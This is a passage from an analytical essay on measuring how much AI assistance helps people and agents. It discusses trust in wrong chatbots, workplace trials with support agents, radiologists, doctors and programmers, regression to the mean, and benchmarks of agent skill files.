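The weak control group makes this hard to test. Its model looked the same to users but gave no forecasts, so it was close to a placebo. The group with the badly instructed GPT-4 Turbo still beat the control group, which shows that the model provided something useful. To find out whether the bad instructions did harm, the researchers would have needed another group using GPT-4 Turbo with ordinary instructions.

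Trimming extreme errors may also have hidden some harm. Participants could enter any number, and on some questions the groups' errors differed by a factor of up to a thousand. Schoenegger and colleagues therefore trimmed the largest and smallest 5% of errors in every group, although they had planned to do so only in the control group. Some trimming was probably unavoidable, but people who trust an overconfident assistant are also likely to make extreme forecasts.

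### Assistants that are always wrong

The forecasters could not get feedback during the study on whether their assistant was any good, because the true figures would not be known for weeks. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such feedback matters. In the first three experiments, university students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer.

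The chatbot argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations with some students, and for the wrong answer in all four with others. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student, and the researchers recorded how often students switched to its answer.

| Final question | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Switched after four right answers from the chatbot | Switched after four wrong answers from the chatbot |
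|---|---|---|---|
| Student was unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student was unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student was confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student was confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who got feedback followed the unreliable chatbot much less often. Without feedback, they followed it about as often as the reliable one, and the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. In the last two rows, the students' own answers were right and their average confidence was 95%, so these figures directly measure h, the rate at which people give up right answers for wrong advice.

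Even with feedback, many students trusted a bad chatbot too much. On a question with two options, a chatbot that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because the other option must be correct. Unsure students still followed the chatbot's advice 61% of the time after four errors in a row. They weren't paid for accuracy, so they may have had little reason to resist the advice.

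The conversation made the advice more persuasive. Jones and colleagues gave some students a one-line message that only named an answer. When these students were confident and right, they switched answers in 17% of cases overall, compared with 42% for those who had a conversation. Feedback also reduced trust in an unreliable source of one-line messages, so students could learn that a source was bad without hearing bad arguments.

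Students without feedback noticed some of the chatbot's errors. In the early conversations of the third experiment, they adopted its answer 81% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, but only 48% of the time when it was wrong. They often resisted its wrong answers but did not become more wary of it on the final question. In the second experiment, students rated the unreliable chatbot as wrong more often than the reliable one, but followed both equally.

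Jones and colleagues combined all four experiments to estimate how confidence affects these choices. They used only first and final conversations so that the chatbot's record would not distort the comparison.

| Confidence in first answer | Switched from wrong to right (f) | Switched from right to wrong (h) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% |
| 90% | 77% | 60% |

At 50% confidence, the two rates are nearly equal, so a person's skill would not hide the quality of the help. At 90% confidence, h is lower than f but still very high. With those rates, a person who gets 90% of questions right without help would score about 25 points higher with an adviser who is right 80% of the time than with one who is right 40% of the time, compared with a difference of 4 points for the ideal listener. People who defer this much can't tell good help from bad, but a researcher with the answer key could easily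 tell from their scores.

The experiments made it unusually hard for students to judge the chatbot for themselves. For the first four conversations, the researchers chose questions that each student had answered confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. A chatbot that was always right and one that was always wrong therefore each agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice. Without feedback, students could tell which one they had only from its arguments.

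A more capable recipient would have had more evidence of the adviser's quality. If she is right on 90% of questions, an always-wrong adviser contradicts nine out of ten of her answers, while an always-right one contradicts only one. She could recognise the bad adviser within a few questions, even though her good results might hide the poor advice from everyone else.

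## Doctors, support agents and programmers of different skill

Workplace studies usually give everyone the same AI and compare workers of different skill. Because they test only one assistant, they can't show directly whether skilled workers hide the difference between good and bad help. They do show how much each group gains, but readers can easily mistake a small gain among experts for a sign of poor advice.

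### A tool trained on the best agents' chats

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large business-software company. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small American firms in chats that lasted about 40 minutes. An assistant built on GPT-3 suggested replies, which agents could send, edit or ignore. Its makers had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of top performers.

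The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Agents first had to attend a three-hour training session, and only two people taught these sessions. To avoid disrupting the service, managers sent members of the same team to different sessions, so for several months some agents had the assistant while close colleagues did not. The researchers compared how each agent's output changed after they got the assistant with how output changed over the same months among agents without it.

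This staggered rollout is weaker evidence than random assignment because managers chose who went first. Agents who eventually got the assistant were already resolving 2.0 problems an hour, against 1.7 for those who never did. Comparing agents with their own earlier results and adjusting for experience lowered the estimated gain from 24% to 15%.

The gain varied with skill, which the researchers measured by combining speed, the share of problems resolved and customer satisfaction. The lowest fifth of agents resolved 36% more problems an hour with the assistant. The highest fifth showed no significant change in that rate, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. The gain also shrank with experience, from about 0.7 more resolved problems an hour for agents in their first month to none for those with more than a year in the job.

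### Why the best agents gained so little

If the assistant suggests exactly what the company's best agent would have written, a beginner who follows it improves a lot, but the best agent gains nothing because her own work is already as good as the advice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, since the assistant had learned from the top agents' chats.

On average, agents followed 38% of the assistant's suggestions, and the rates were similar across skill groups. Ignoring the assistant therefore probably explains little of why the best agents gained less than others.

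The harm from some suggestions may have cancelled out the benefit of others. The researchers think the assistant may have distracted top agents, or tempted them to send an adequate reply when they could have written a better one, which would explain why the quality of their chats fell slightly. Top agents still followed more suggestions as the months passed.

Similar gains can have different causes. The assistant shortened chats about the most common topics, payroll and account access, by about 10%, chats about moderately rare topics by 14%, and chats about the rarest by 11%. Agents probably needed little help with common problems, whereas the assistant had little training data on the rarest ones and sometimes offered no suggestion.

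### How luck can look like a benefit for weak performers

Larger gains among low scorers can also appear when the help does nothing. People who do unusually badly on one test tend to do better on the next, because part of their low score was bad luck. High scorers tend to fall back for the same reason. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It misleads researchers who use a single noisy test both to rank people by skill and to set the baseline for their gains.

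Suppose equal numbers of doctors have true accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. On any test, luck adds or subtracts 10 points with equal probability. The 60% doctors score 50 or 70, the 70% doctors 60 or 80, and the 80% doctors 70 or 90. A researcher puts those who scored 50 or 60 in a low group, those who scored 70 in a middle group and those who scored 80 or 90 in a high group. All the doctors then get an AI that changes none of their answers.

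| Group on first test | First test, no AI | Second test, no AI | Third test, useless AI | Apparent gain since first test | Gain since second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 55% | 65% | 65% | +10 points | 0 |
| Middle | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| High | 85% | 75% | 75% | −10 points | 0 |

The low group includes doctors whose true score is 70% but who had bad luck, so its true average is 65%, not 55%. With the first test as the baseline, the AI therefore seems to help weak doctors and harm strong ones. Researchers can avoid this by using the first test only to rank the doctors and a second test as the baseline. Luck on the second test is unrelated to a doctor's group, so it averages out and the false gains disappear.

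*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this matters with real data. In the study, 140 radiologists examined chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and estimated the probability of 15 findings on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers measured how far each estimate was from the truth.

When researchers measured doctors' unaided error and their gain from AI on the same cases, each extra point of error was associated with about 0.36 points more improvement. The association was no longer statistically significant when they measured error on one set of cases and gain on another, and they called the first result "hallucinated". Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit either.

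A separate test makes a real relationship harder to detect. Luck puts some people in the wrong group, so the groups differ less in true skill than their first scores suggest. In the example, the low and high groups are 30 points apart on the first test but only 10 in true accuracy. Yu and colleagues corrected for this, but their result still doesn't prove that skill makes no difference.

Luck in starting scores is especially likely to mislead in very small studies. *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model* describes two radiologists, and only the one who started with the lower performance improved significantly with AI. It reasonably suggests that the other had reached a ceiling, but with only two people, luck could produce the same pattern.

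### Checking the customer-support results

Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered whether regression to the mean could explain their results. They averaged agents' performance over three months before ranking them, which reduces the role of luck, and saw no sign of the convergence between low and high performers that regression to the mean predicts. The results for experience are more convincing. Luck does not affect how long an agent has been in the job, so regression to the mean cannot explain why newer agents gained more.

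*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at the online retailer Alibaba in which the danger seems greater. In early 2024, Alibaba randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 fairly new support agents an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution. On average, the assistant raised customer ratings by 0.04 on a five-point scale. The researchers divided agents into fifths by their ratings in the four weeks before the trial.

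| Agents by earlier rating | Before, agents given the assistant | During, same agents | Change | Estimated effect of the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 2.18 | 2.98 | +0.80 | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | 2.88 | 3.15 | +0.26 | +0.19 |
| Third fifth | 3.27 | 3.41 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | 3.64 | 3.67 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Highest fifth | 4.01 | 3.85 | −0.16 | −0.28 |

Worse advice does not seem to explain the decline among the best agents, because the assistant's diagnosis matched the agent's final one about equally often in the highest and lowest fifths. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted the best agents' routines. These agents handled several chats at once, and they spent longer away from each customer when they used the assistant.

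But the same ratings were used to rank the agents and to set their baseline. An agent had about 38 rated chats in the earlier four weeks, and individual ratings varied so widely that luck would typically shift an agent's average by about 0.3 points. By a rough calculation, that alone would raise the lowest fifth's ratings by about 0.2 points and lower the highest fifth's by about 0.16. The highest fifth's ratings actually fell by that much.

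A randomised control group can remove this problem if the analysis compares low-rated agents with and without the assistant, since both groups would rebound. However, the estimated effect for the lowest fifth is almost identical to the total rise in their ratings. Low-rated agents without the assistant should also have improved somewhat through luck and practice, so the analysis may not have removed the rebound. Another sign of decline at the top is that customers of the highest fifth came back with the same problem 0.9 percentage points more often. Luck is a less likely explanation for this increase because the researchers did not use that measure to rank agents.

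### Radiologists who misjudged the AI's advice

Yu and colleagues gave everyone the same AI, but the quality of its advice varied from case to case. The radiologists' average error fell by 0.7 points when the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the truth, and rose by almost 17 when the prediction was off by more than 80. Even trained specialists often failed to reject bad advice, so their results reflected its quality. But the larger figure comes from only 371 estimates, and Yu and colleagues warn that those cases may have differed in other ways.

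Radiologists who did better alone also did better with the AI, much as chatbot users who did better alone tended to do better with the chatbot. The radiologists' skill predicted their final accuracy far better than it predicted how much the AI helped them.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, although information that the AI lacked did. They attribute this to radiologists giving the AI's predictions too little weight and mistakenly treating them as independent of their own evidence. For example, if a radiologist and the AI both suspect a problem because of the same faint shadow on an X-ray, a radiologist who treats the AI's prediction as independent evidence partly counts that shadow twice.

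The predictions contained useful information, so a ceiling effect does not explain this result. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists learn to use that information better, hospitals should usually assign each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

Willingness to follow an AI can also change while people use it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it reported. By the second year they rejected 12%, although some still rejected half and others accepted almost all. A trial in the first months could therefore give a different result from one two years later, even with the same AI and the same doctors. Greater agreement doesn't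 show that diagnoses improved, because radiologists may have accepted more false alarms as well as more real clots.

### Doctors who scored below their adviser

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a better-known example of underused advice. In this trial, 50 doctors had up to an hour to work through written descriptions of difficult cases. All of them could use ordinary reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Experts who did not know which doctors had GPT-4 graded both the reasoning and the diagnosis.

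| | Median score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with reference sources | 74% |
| Doctors with reference sources and GPT-4 | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

The difference between the two groups of doctors could easily be chance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the trial's margin of error rules out a large benefit from GPT-4 but not a modest one. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the doctors with GPT-4 took 519 seconds per case and the others took 565, a difference that could also be chance.

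The doctors had room to improve with GPT-4's help, since they scored about 26 points short of perfect and GPT-4 alone did much better. A floor effect also seems unlikely, since trained doctors should be able to understand a written diagnosis and the reasons for it.

It is less clear where the benefit was lost. The doctors may have asked poor questions and so never seen advice as good as GPT-4's own answers. They may also have seen good advice and dismissed it because it contradicted their first impression. Goh and colleagues suggested both explanations but did not test them. As with the chatbot users, scoring what the model told each doctor would help distinguish them.

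Later trials changed the task or the tool. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to treat or manage patients in five written cases, and those with GPT-4 scored roughly 6 points higher than those without. So doctors can benefit from the same model on a different kind of question. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial in which doctors again made diagnoses, but used a version of GPT-4 with instructions for working with them. This addresses the possibility that doctors in the first trial lacked practice in questioning a chatbot. If doctors score higher when the instructions change but the underlying model doesn't, the obstacle was at least partly how the advice reached them.

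### Programmers and the time they take

Measuring time avoids the ceiling on success rates, because someone who completes every task can still work faster or slower. It also counts the time spent writing instructions, waiting for a reply and checking it.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The trial timed sixteen programmers on 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. AI use was randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

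An AI can slow a programmer down even when most of its suggestions are good. Suppose the AI writes a draft for each task, a usable draft saves 60% of the time the programmer would otherwise need, and asking for and checking a draft always takes 25 minutes.

| | Slower programmer | Faster programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 100 minutes | 60 minutes |
| AI drafts usable half the time | 95 minutes (−5%) | 67 minutes (+12%) |
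| AI drafts always usable | 65 minutes (−35%) | 49 minutes (−18%) |

With the same imperfect AI, the slower programmer gains and the faster one loses, because the 25 minutes are a larger share of the faster programmer's time. But improving the AI changes each programmer's result by 30 percentage points, so in this example the faster programmer's times show the difference in the AIs' quality just as clearly as the slower one's. The result would be different if faster programmers spotted bad drafts immediately or needed less time to check good ones.

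People who work slowly may have more time to save. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a review, reports that AI systems that write medical notes mainly save time for doctors who were slow at paperwork, while efficient doctors gain very little.

Not all programmers show this pattern. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and estimated that AI reduced their time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. Engineers who coded for more hours a day were faster with AI. Hours of coding are only a rough measure of skill. The Google engineers also all did a task the researchers chose, whereas METR's programmers worked on projects they already knew.

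METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones.

| Programmers | Change in time with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later trial, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later trial, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR (2026) considers the later figures unreliable and thinks the real savings were probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

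Such choices can hide useful help completely. Suppose AI halves the time a programmer needs for half of her tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If she submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged more people from working without AI.

The time spent on each task became harder to measure as programmers began to run several AI agents at once or do other work while an agent was busy, because an hour could include progress on several tasks. Some also produced work of different quality with AI, or gave up on tasks when they could not use it. Comparing completion times misses both differences. METR is considering giving everyone fixed tasks, which would prevent programmers from withholding the ones where AI helps most. It could also randomly assign each programmer to do all their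 tasks either with or without AI, but it expects this would make it even harder to recruit people who don't want to work without AI.

### Teams compared with their better member

Most of these trials compare people who have AI with people who don't. A stricter test is whether a person and an AI together beat whichever of them does better alone. The doctors with GPT-4 failed this test because they scored 16 points lower than GPT-4 alone, though slightly higher than the doctors without it.

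*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 106 studies that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, describes a newer version that AI agents update automatically. This version covers 420 papers, nearly all of them new, on generative AI such as chatbots. The table gives average differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

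| Meta-analysis | Together, compared with people alone | Together, compared with the better member |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, mostly older kinds of AI | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| 2026, generative AI | +0.53 | −0.35 |

The ideal listener in the crossword example never falls below her adviser's score or her own. An average shortfall therefore suggests that people often reject good advice, accept bad advice or fail to get the best advice the AI could give, but it doesn't show which. The 2026 comparison with the better member also relies on 171 of the 1,955 results, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone.

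AI improved people's performance much more when the AI was stronger than the person. This could be because skilled people have less to gain, but it could equally be because weaker AIs give worse advice. Comparing the person's score with the AI's cannot separate these explanations, since a person can score higher either because they are very good or because the AI is very bad.

Comparing the team with its better member is also slightly biased against the team. Suppose a person, an AI and the two together would all score 70% in the long run, but luck moves each measured score up or down by a few points. The higher of the first two scores will average more than 70%, so the team will seem worse on average. This bias is largest when the two members are about equally good, and it is far too small to explain the 16-point gap in the diagnosis trial.

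Teams did better in the 2026 analysis when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This fits Agarwal and colleagues' proposal to give each case to either the radiologist or the AI. But the experiments that divided the work also differed in other ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled trials to test whether the division itself helps.

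## AI agents given written instructions or search tools

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running programs and editing files as it goes. Developers often give agents written instructions for particular kinds of work, known as skills. Each skill is a folder containing a main instruction file and sometimes programs, templates or reference documents. According to *SkillNet* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), an agent at first sees only each skill's name and a short description, and it opens and follows the full instructions if the description matches the task.

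Here the recipient is an agent, and the help is a skill, a file of written instructions. A chatbot's advice depends on how people ask for it, but a skill's text is the same for every reader, so researchers can give identical help to agents of very different ability. The skill may still not help if the agent never opens the file, ignores what it reads or can't carry out the instructions.

### Tasks with and without skills

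*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks in eight fields, nearly all of which would take a specialist more than an hour. It used 18 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness, the software through which the model runs commands and finds skills. Every configuration attempted each task three times with skills and three times without, and a program checked the results. The task instructions never mentioned which skill to use, and reviewers rejected skills that gave away the answer to a specific task.

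The average pass rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them. In one task, agents had to use river flow records to identify places at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they improvised a statistical method and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that named the method US government hydrologists use and explained how to run it, they passed 68.5% of the time.

Skills helped agents much more in natural science than in mathematics, although agents had similar room to improve in both. Without skills, agents passed 42.0% of science tasks and 45.7% of mathematics tasks. With skills, their pass rates rose by 28.8 points in science and only 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that the models' training had already covered more of what the mathematics skills explained. If so, the mathematics skills may have been just as well written as the science skills.

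The researchers' task selection favours finding an effect. Contributors submitted 400 tasks, and reviewers ran agents on them with and without skills, rejecting those that showed no measurable difference or that agents could solve without guidance. This avoids ceiling effects, but it also removes cases in which skills are useless. Suppose skills add 20 points on 40 tasks out of 100 and nothing on the other 60. The average uplift is 8 points, but it rises to 20 if reviewers discard the 60 tasks. The skills in the study were also unusually good, averaging 10.1 out of 12 on the researchers' quality scale, compared with 6.2 for published skills in general.

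Agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, or four fewer successes in 54 runs, which could easily be chance.

### Uplift as a share of headroom

Li and colleagues also report normalised gain, a measure they take from a 1998 survey of physics teaching by Richard Hake. It divides uplift by headroom:

normalised gain = (result with help − result without help) / (100% − result without help)

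A recipient that improves from 90% to 95% and one that improves from 0% to 50% both have a normalised gain of 50%, because each now passes half the tasks it used to fail.

| Model and harness | Without skills | With skills | Uplift | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 points | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, OpenHands | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 points | 15.5% |
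| GLM 5.1, OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 points | 38.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7, OpenHands | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 points | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 points | 4.9% |

Measured in points, MiniMax M2.7 gained slightly more than GPT-5.5. As a share of headroom, GPT-5.5 gained far more.

In the crossword model, normalised gain assumes that a recipient never gives up a right answer (h = 0). Uplift is then (1 − s)fq. Dividing by the headroom, 1 − s, leaves fq, which is how often the help is right multiplied by how often a recipient who doesn't know the answer follows it. The result no longer depends on the recipient's own skill, which is what someone judging the help would want.

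This works only if the help is equally good, and equally easy to use, on the tasks each recipient fails. GPT-5.5 failed about half the tasks and MiniMax M2.7 failed four fifths. The tasks GPT-5.5 failed were probably harder on average than those MiniMax M2.7 failed, so passing a third of them with help may be more impressive than it looks.

Normalised gain also exaggerates harm to stronger agents. Suppose a useless skill makes every agent fail 2% of the tasks it would have passed. An agent that passes half of its tasks alone loses one percentage point, for a normalised gain of −2%. An agent that passes 90% loses 1.8 points, for a normalised gain of −18%. The same skill therefore looks nine times as harmful with the stronger agent. The measure similarly exaggerates the effect of luck when there is little headroom.

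Chance affects these results even though every configuration had plenty of room to improve. Each pass rate comes from 261 runs and could be off by 5 or 6 points, so the one-point difference in uplift between GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M2.7 is too small to distinguish from chance. By a rough calculation that treats all runs as independent, the 12-point difference in their normalised gains could also be chance.

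Across all 18 configurations, the pass rate without skills had almost no correlation with uplift. Excluding the weakest configuration, the correlation was about −0.3, so stronger agents gained somewhat less, but with so few configurations this could be chance.

### Unopened files and weak agents

The weakest configuration, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained only 4.1 points despite having 84% headroom. MiniMax M2.7 started almost as low but gained four times as much, so a low starting score does not by itself prevent an agent from using help.

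Part of the reason is that Flash Lite opened a skill for the task in only 46% of its runs, compared with 71% for MiniMax M2.7. If unopened skills made no difference, Flash Lite gained about 9 points in the runs where it opened one, and MiniMax M2.7 gained about 24. Flash Lite therefore seems to have had trouble both finding the instructions and using them, which would be a floor effect. This comparison is rough, because the two agents may have opened skills on different tasks.

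The harness also affected how often the model opened the skills it was given. With the same skills available, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them in 54% of its runs in OpenHands and 90% in Gemini CLI, Google's own harness. Its uplift was 19.0 points in OpenHands and 24.8 points in Gemini CLI.

Li and colleagues also tested help that was probably worse. They had three configurations write their own skills for each task, and a fresh session of the same model could then use those skills.

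| Model and harness | No skills | Skills the model wrote | Skills experts chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The comparison is weak evidence of how capable agents respond to bad instructions, even though its differences of 26 to 36 points seem to show that their results clearly reflect the quality of their help. The researchers read 12 transcripts from the Codex and Gemini runs, and in ten of them the agent never looked at the skills. Bad advice in the skills therefore can't explain why these agents did worse than with no skills. In Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes used up the time for the task itself.

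### Help that matters on only a few tasks

An average over many tasks can hide help that is valuable on a few of them. In *SKILLS*, Brett (2026) reports a March 2026 study in which agents used simulated company systems, with or without a skill, to do 37 jobs in telecommunications operations, such as reporting incidents and investigating orders. Brett put the skill's full text into the agent's instructions, so the agent couldn't leave it unopened.

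Nine of the jobs depended on rules that appeared only in the skills. One rule gave faults a weight of 10 if they affected Platinum customers, 7 for Gold and 4 for Silver. An agent can't work out such numbers from general knowledge, however capable it is. The next table gives the results for GLM-5 Turbo, which had the highest score without skills among the five main model settings.

| Jobs | Number | Without skills | With skills |
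|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 75% | 75% |
| Moderate | 15 | 87% | 87% |
| Difficult | 9 | 78% | 78% |
| Needing rules found only in the skills | 9 | 56% | 89% |
| All, as reported | 37 | 73.0% | 78.4% |

The skills added only 5.4 points overall, but 33 points where they supplied missing rules. Brett concludes that aggregate uplift is "an unreliable quality signal for capable models" and recommends reporting results separately by difficulty.

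The evidence for this is thin. Each agent attempted each job once, so the rise from 56% to 89% means eight successes instead of five, which could be chance. All five settings gained three or four successes on these nine jobs, which is more convincing, but Brett had revised the skills after seeing results on the same jobs. GLM-5 Turbo also completed five of the nine without the skills, so those jobs depended on the unpublished rules less than Brett intended. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, because successes rise from 28 to 31 when calculated from the four groups but from 27 to 29 when calculated from the overall percentages.

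The arithmetic behind the warning is correct, though. Nine jobs are about a quarter of the total, so a 33-point gain on them raises the average by only 8 points. If the study had included 100 more routine jobs, the same skills would have raised it by about 2 points.

A better model can shrink uplift in the same way. In NVIDIA's *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*, Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) compared several models in the Codex harness. GPT-5.5 scored much higher without skills than the other models did, so its uplift was smaller even though its scores with skills were high. Someone who tracked only uplift might think the unchanged skills had got worse. Kevin and colleagues recommend retesting skills after each model update.

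Some tests make this kind of concealment almost inevitable. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) tests each skill on ten software requirements, with and without the skill, and labels it "Golden" if the average improvement is positive and statistically significant, "Harmful" if it is significantly negative, and "Ineffective" otherwise. The significance test calculates how often an average at least as large would arise if each of the ten differences were equally likely to be positive or negative. With five improvements and no losses, that probability is 2 in 32, or 6.25%, above the 5% threshold, so a skill must improve at least six of the ten results. If an agent already satisfies five requirements perfectly, no skill can be labeled "Golden" with that agent, and even a flawless one will be labeled "Ineffective".

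*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) summarises the benchmark's results as limited gains, with some losses where skills conflicted with the project. The gains could be limited because many of the skills are poor, or because the agents already knew how to do the work.

### Tasks that need facts the model lacks

Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing tasks that no recipient can do without the help. In *SkillCenter*, Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared such tasks with ordinary ones. They gave four models either no skill, three skills found by a keyword search of a large library, or the one skill the task required. The models answered in a single attempt instead of working as agents.

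| Tasks | No skill | Skills from keyword search | The skill required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programming and data tasks | 87–96% | 83–96% | not tested |
| Tasks with invented rules | 0% | 0% | 72–100% |
| Details of published experiments | 0% | 0% | 61–78% |

The invented rules included number encodings that nobody could guess. The models lacked details, such as a dose or the size of a group, that they needed to answer the questions about experiments.

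The keyword search worked badly. For the questions about experiments, the library contained the right skill, but the search returned unrelated ones, such as guides to software tools. Every model scored zero on those questions, which made the problem obvious. On the ordinary tasks, models using the same search scored 83% to 96%, and anyone who hadn't seen their scores without it would think the search had worked.

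The search also lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's pass rate there, from 87% to 83%. Irrelevant skills of the same length lowered it about as much, so the extra text probably caused the drop.

In the crossword model, a recipient who knows none of the answers has s = 0, and the success rate is fq. Once the researchers supply the right skill, q is 1, and the score measures how well the model uses what it reads. On the invented rules, GPT-5 mini scored 100% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72%, so recipients differ even when the help is perfect.

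These tasks make help look as valuable as possible because the required skill contained the fact or rule in question. Following it was closer to looking up an answer than to applying general advice. The results show that models can use missing information when they get it, but they don't measure how often models lack such information in real work. Sha and colleagues suggest supplying skills only when there are signs that a model needs them.

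### When stronger agents seem to gain more

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *SkillForgeBench* that uplift rose with ability under one scoring method and showed almost no pattern under another. If skilled recipients have less to gain, uplift should fall as ability rises. They gave eight models 842 tasks in the same harness, with and without skills. Each task had a list of requirements for the finished work. The loose score is the share of requirements the agent met, and the strict score counts only tasks on which it met them all.

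| Model | Loose score, without and with skills | Gain | Strict score, without and with skills | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.8% → 85.7% | 5.9 | 21.7% → 40.9% | 19.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.9% → 84.1% | 7.2 | 20.0% → 36.8% | 16.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.3% → 81.5% | 6.2 | 15.0% → 28.5% | 13.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 66.6% → 71.7% | 5.1 | 5.3% → 13.3% | 8.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.3% → 70.0% | 5.7 | 6.8% → 12.6% | 5.8 |

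The researchers conclude that using a skill well takes considerable ability, so skills can't make up for a weak model. Weak models may well struggle to use skills, as Flash Lite seemed to, but strict scoring would produce much of the pattern even if they didn't.

Suppose every task has eight requirements, roughly the average in a sample that the researchers checked, and an agent meets each one independently. If skills raise the stronger agent's rate of meeting requirements from 79.8% to 85.7%, the share of tasks it completes rises from 16% (0.798⁸) to 29%, a gain of 13 points. If they raise the weaker agent's rate from 64.3% to 70.0%, its share rises from 3% to 6%, a gain of only 3 points. The stronger agent's strict score would therefore rise more than four times as much, even though skills improved both agents' work on individual requirements by nearly the same amount. The actual gains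 in strict score differ by a factor of about three, so the scoring rule alone could account for the whole difference.

Normalised gain supports the researchers' view better. On the loose score, Opus met 29% of the requirements it had previously missed, and Haiku met 16%. This comparison again assumes the two models' missed requirements were equally easy to fix.

The benchmark's design also makes it more likely to show some effect of skills. To draft the requirements, the researchers had one agent do each task with and without the skill, then asked a model to identify what the skill had changed. Experts revised these drafts, but an agent that did the work well in its own way could still fail to meet requirements that came from the skill.

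In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (June 2026), Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues found that smaller models often gained more from skills than larger ones. They tested 19 configurations on about 1,000 tasks generated from 500 published skills. They work at Tessl, a company that runs a registry of skills. A judge model scored each result separately on achieving the goal and on following the skill's instructions, and the overall score combined the two.

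| Model | Overall score without skills | Overall score with skills | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.4 | 84.1 | 19.7 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.6 | 92.7 | 16.2 | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 63.0 | 81.9 | 18.9 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.2 | 88.2 | 13.9 | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 65.9 | 85.9 | 20.0 | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 70.4 | 88.5 | 18.1 | 61% |

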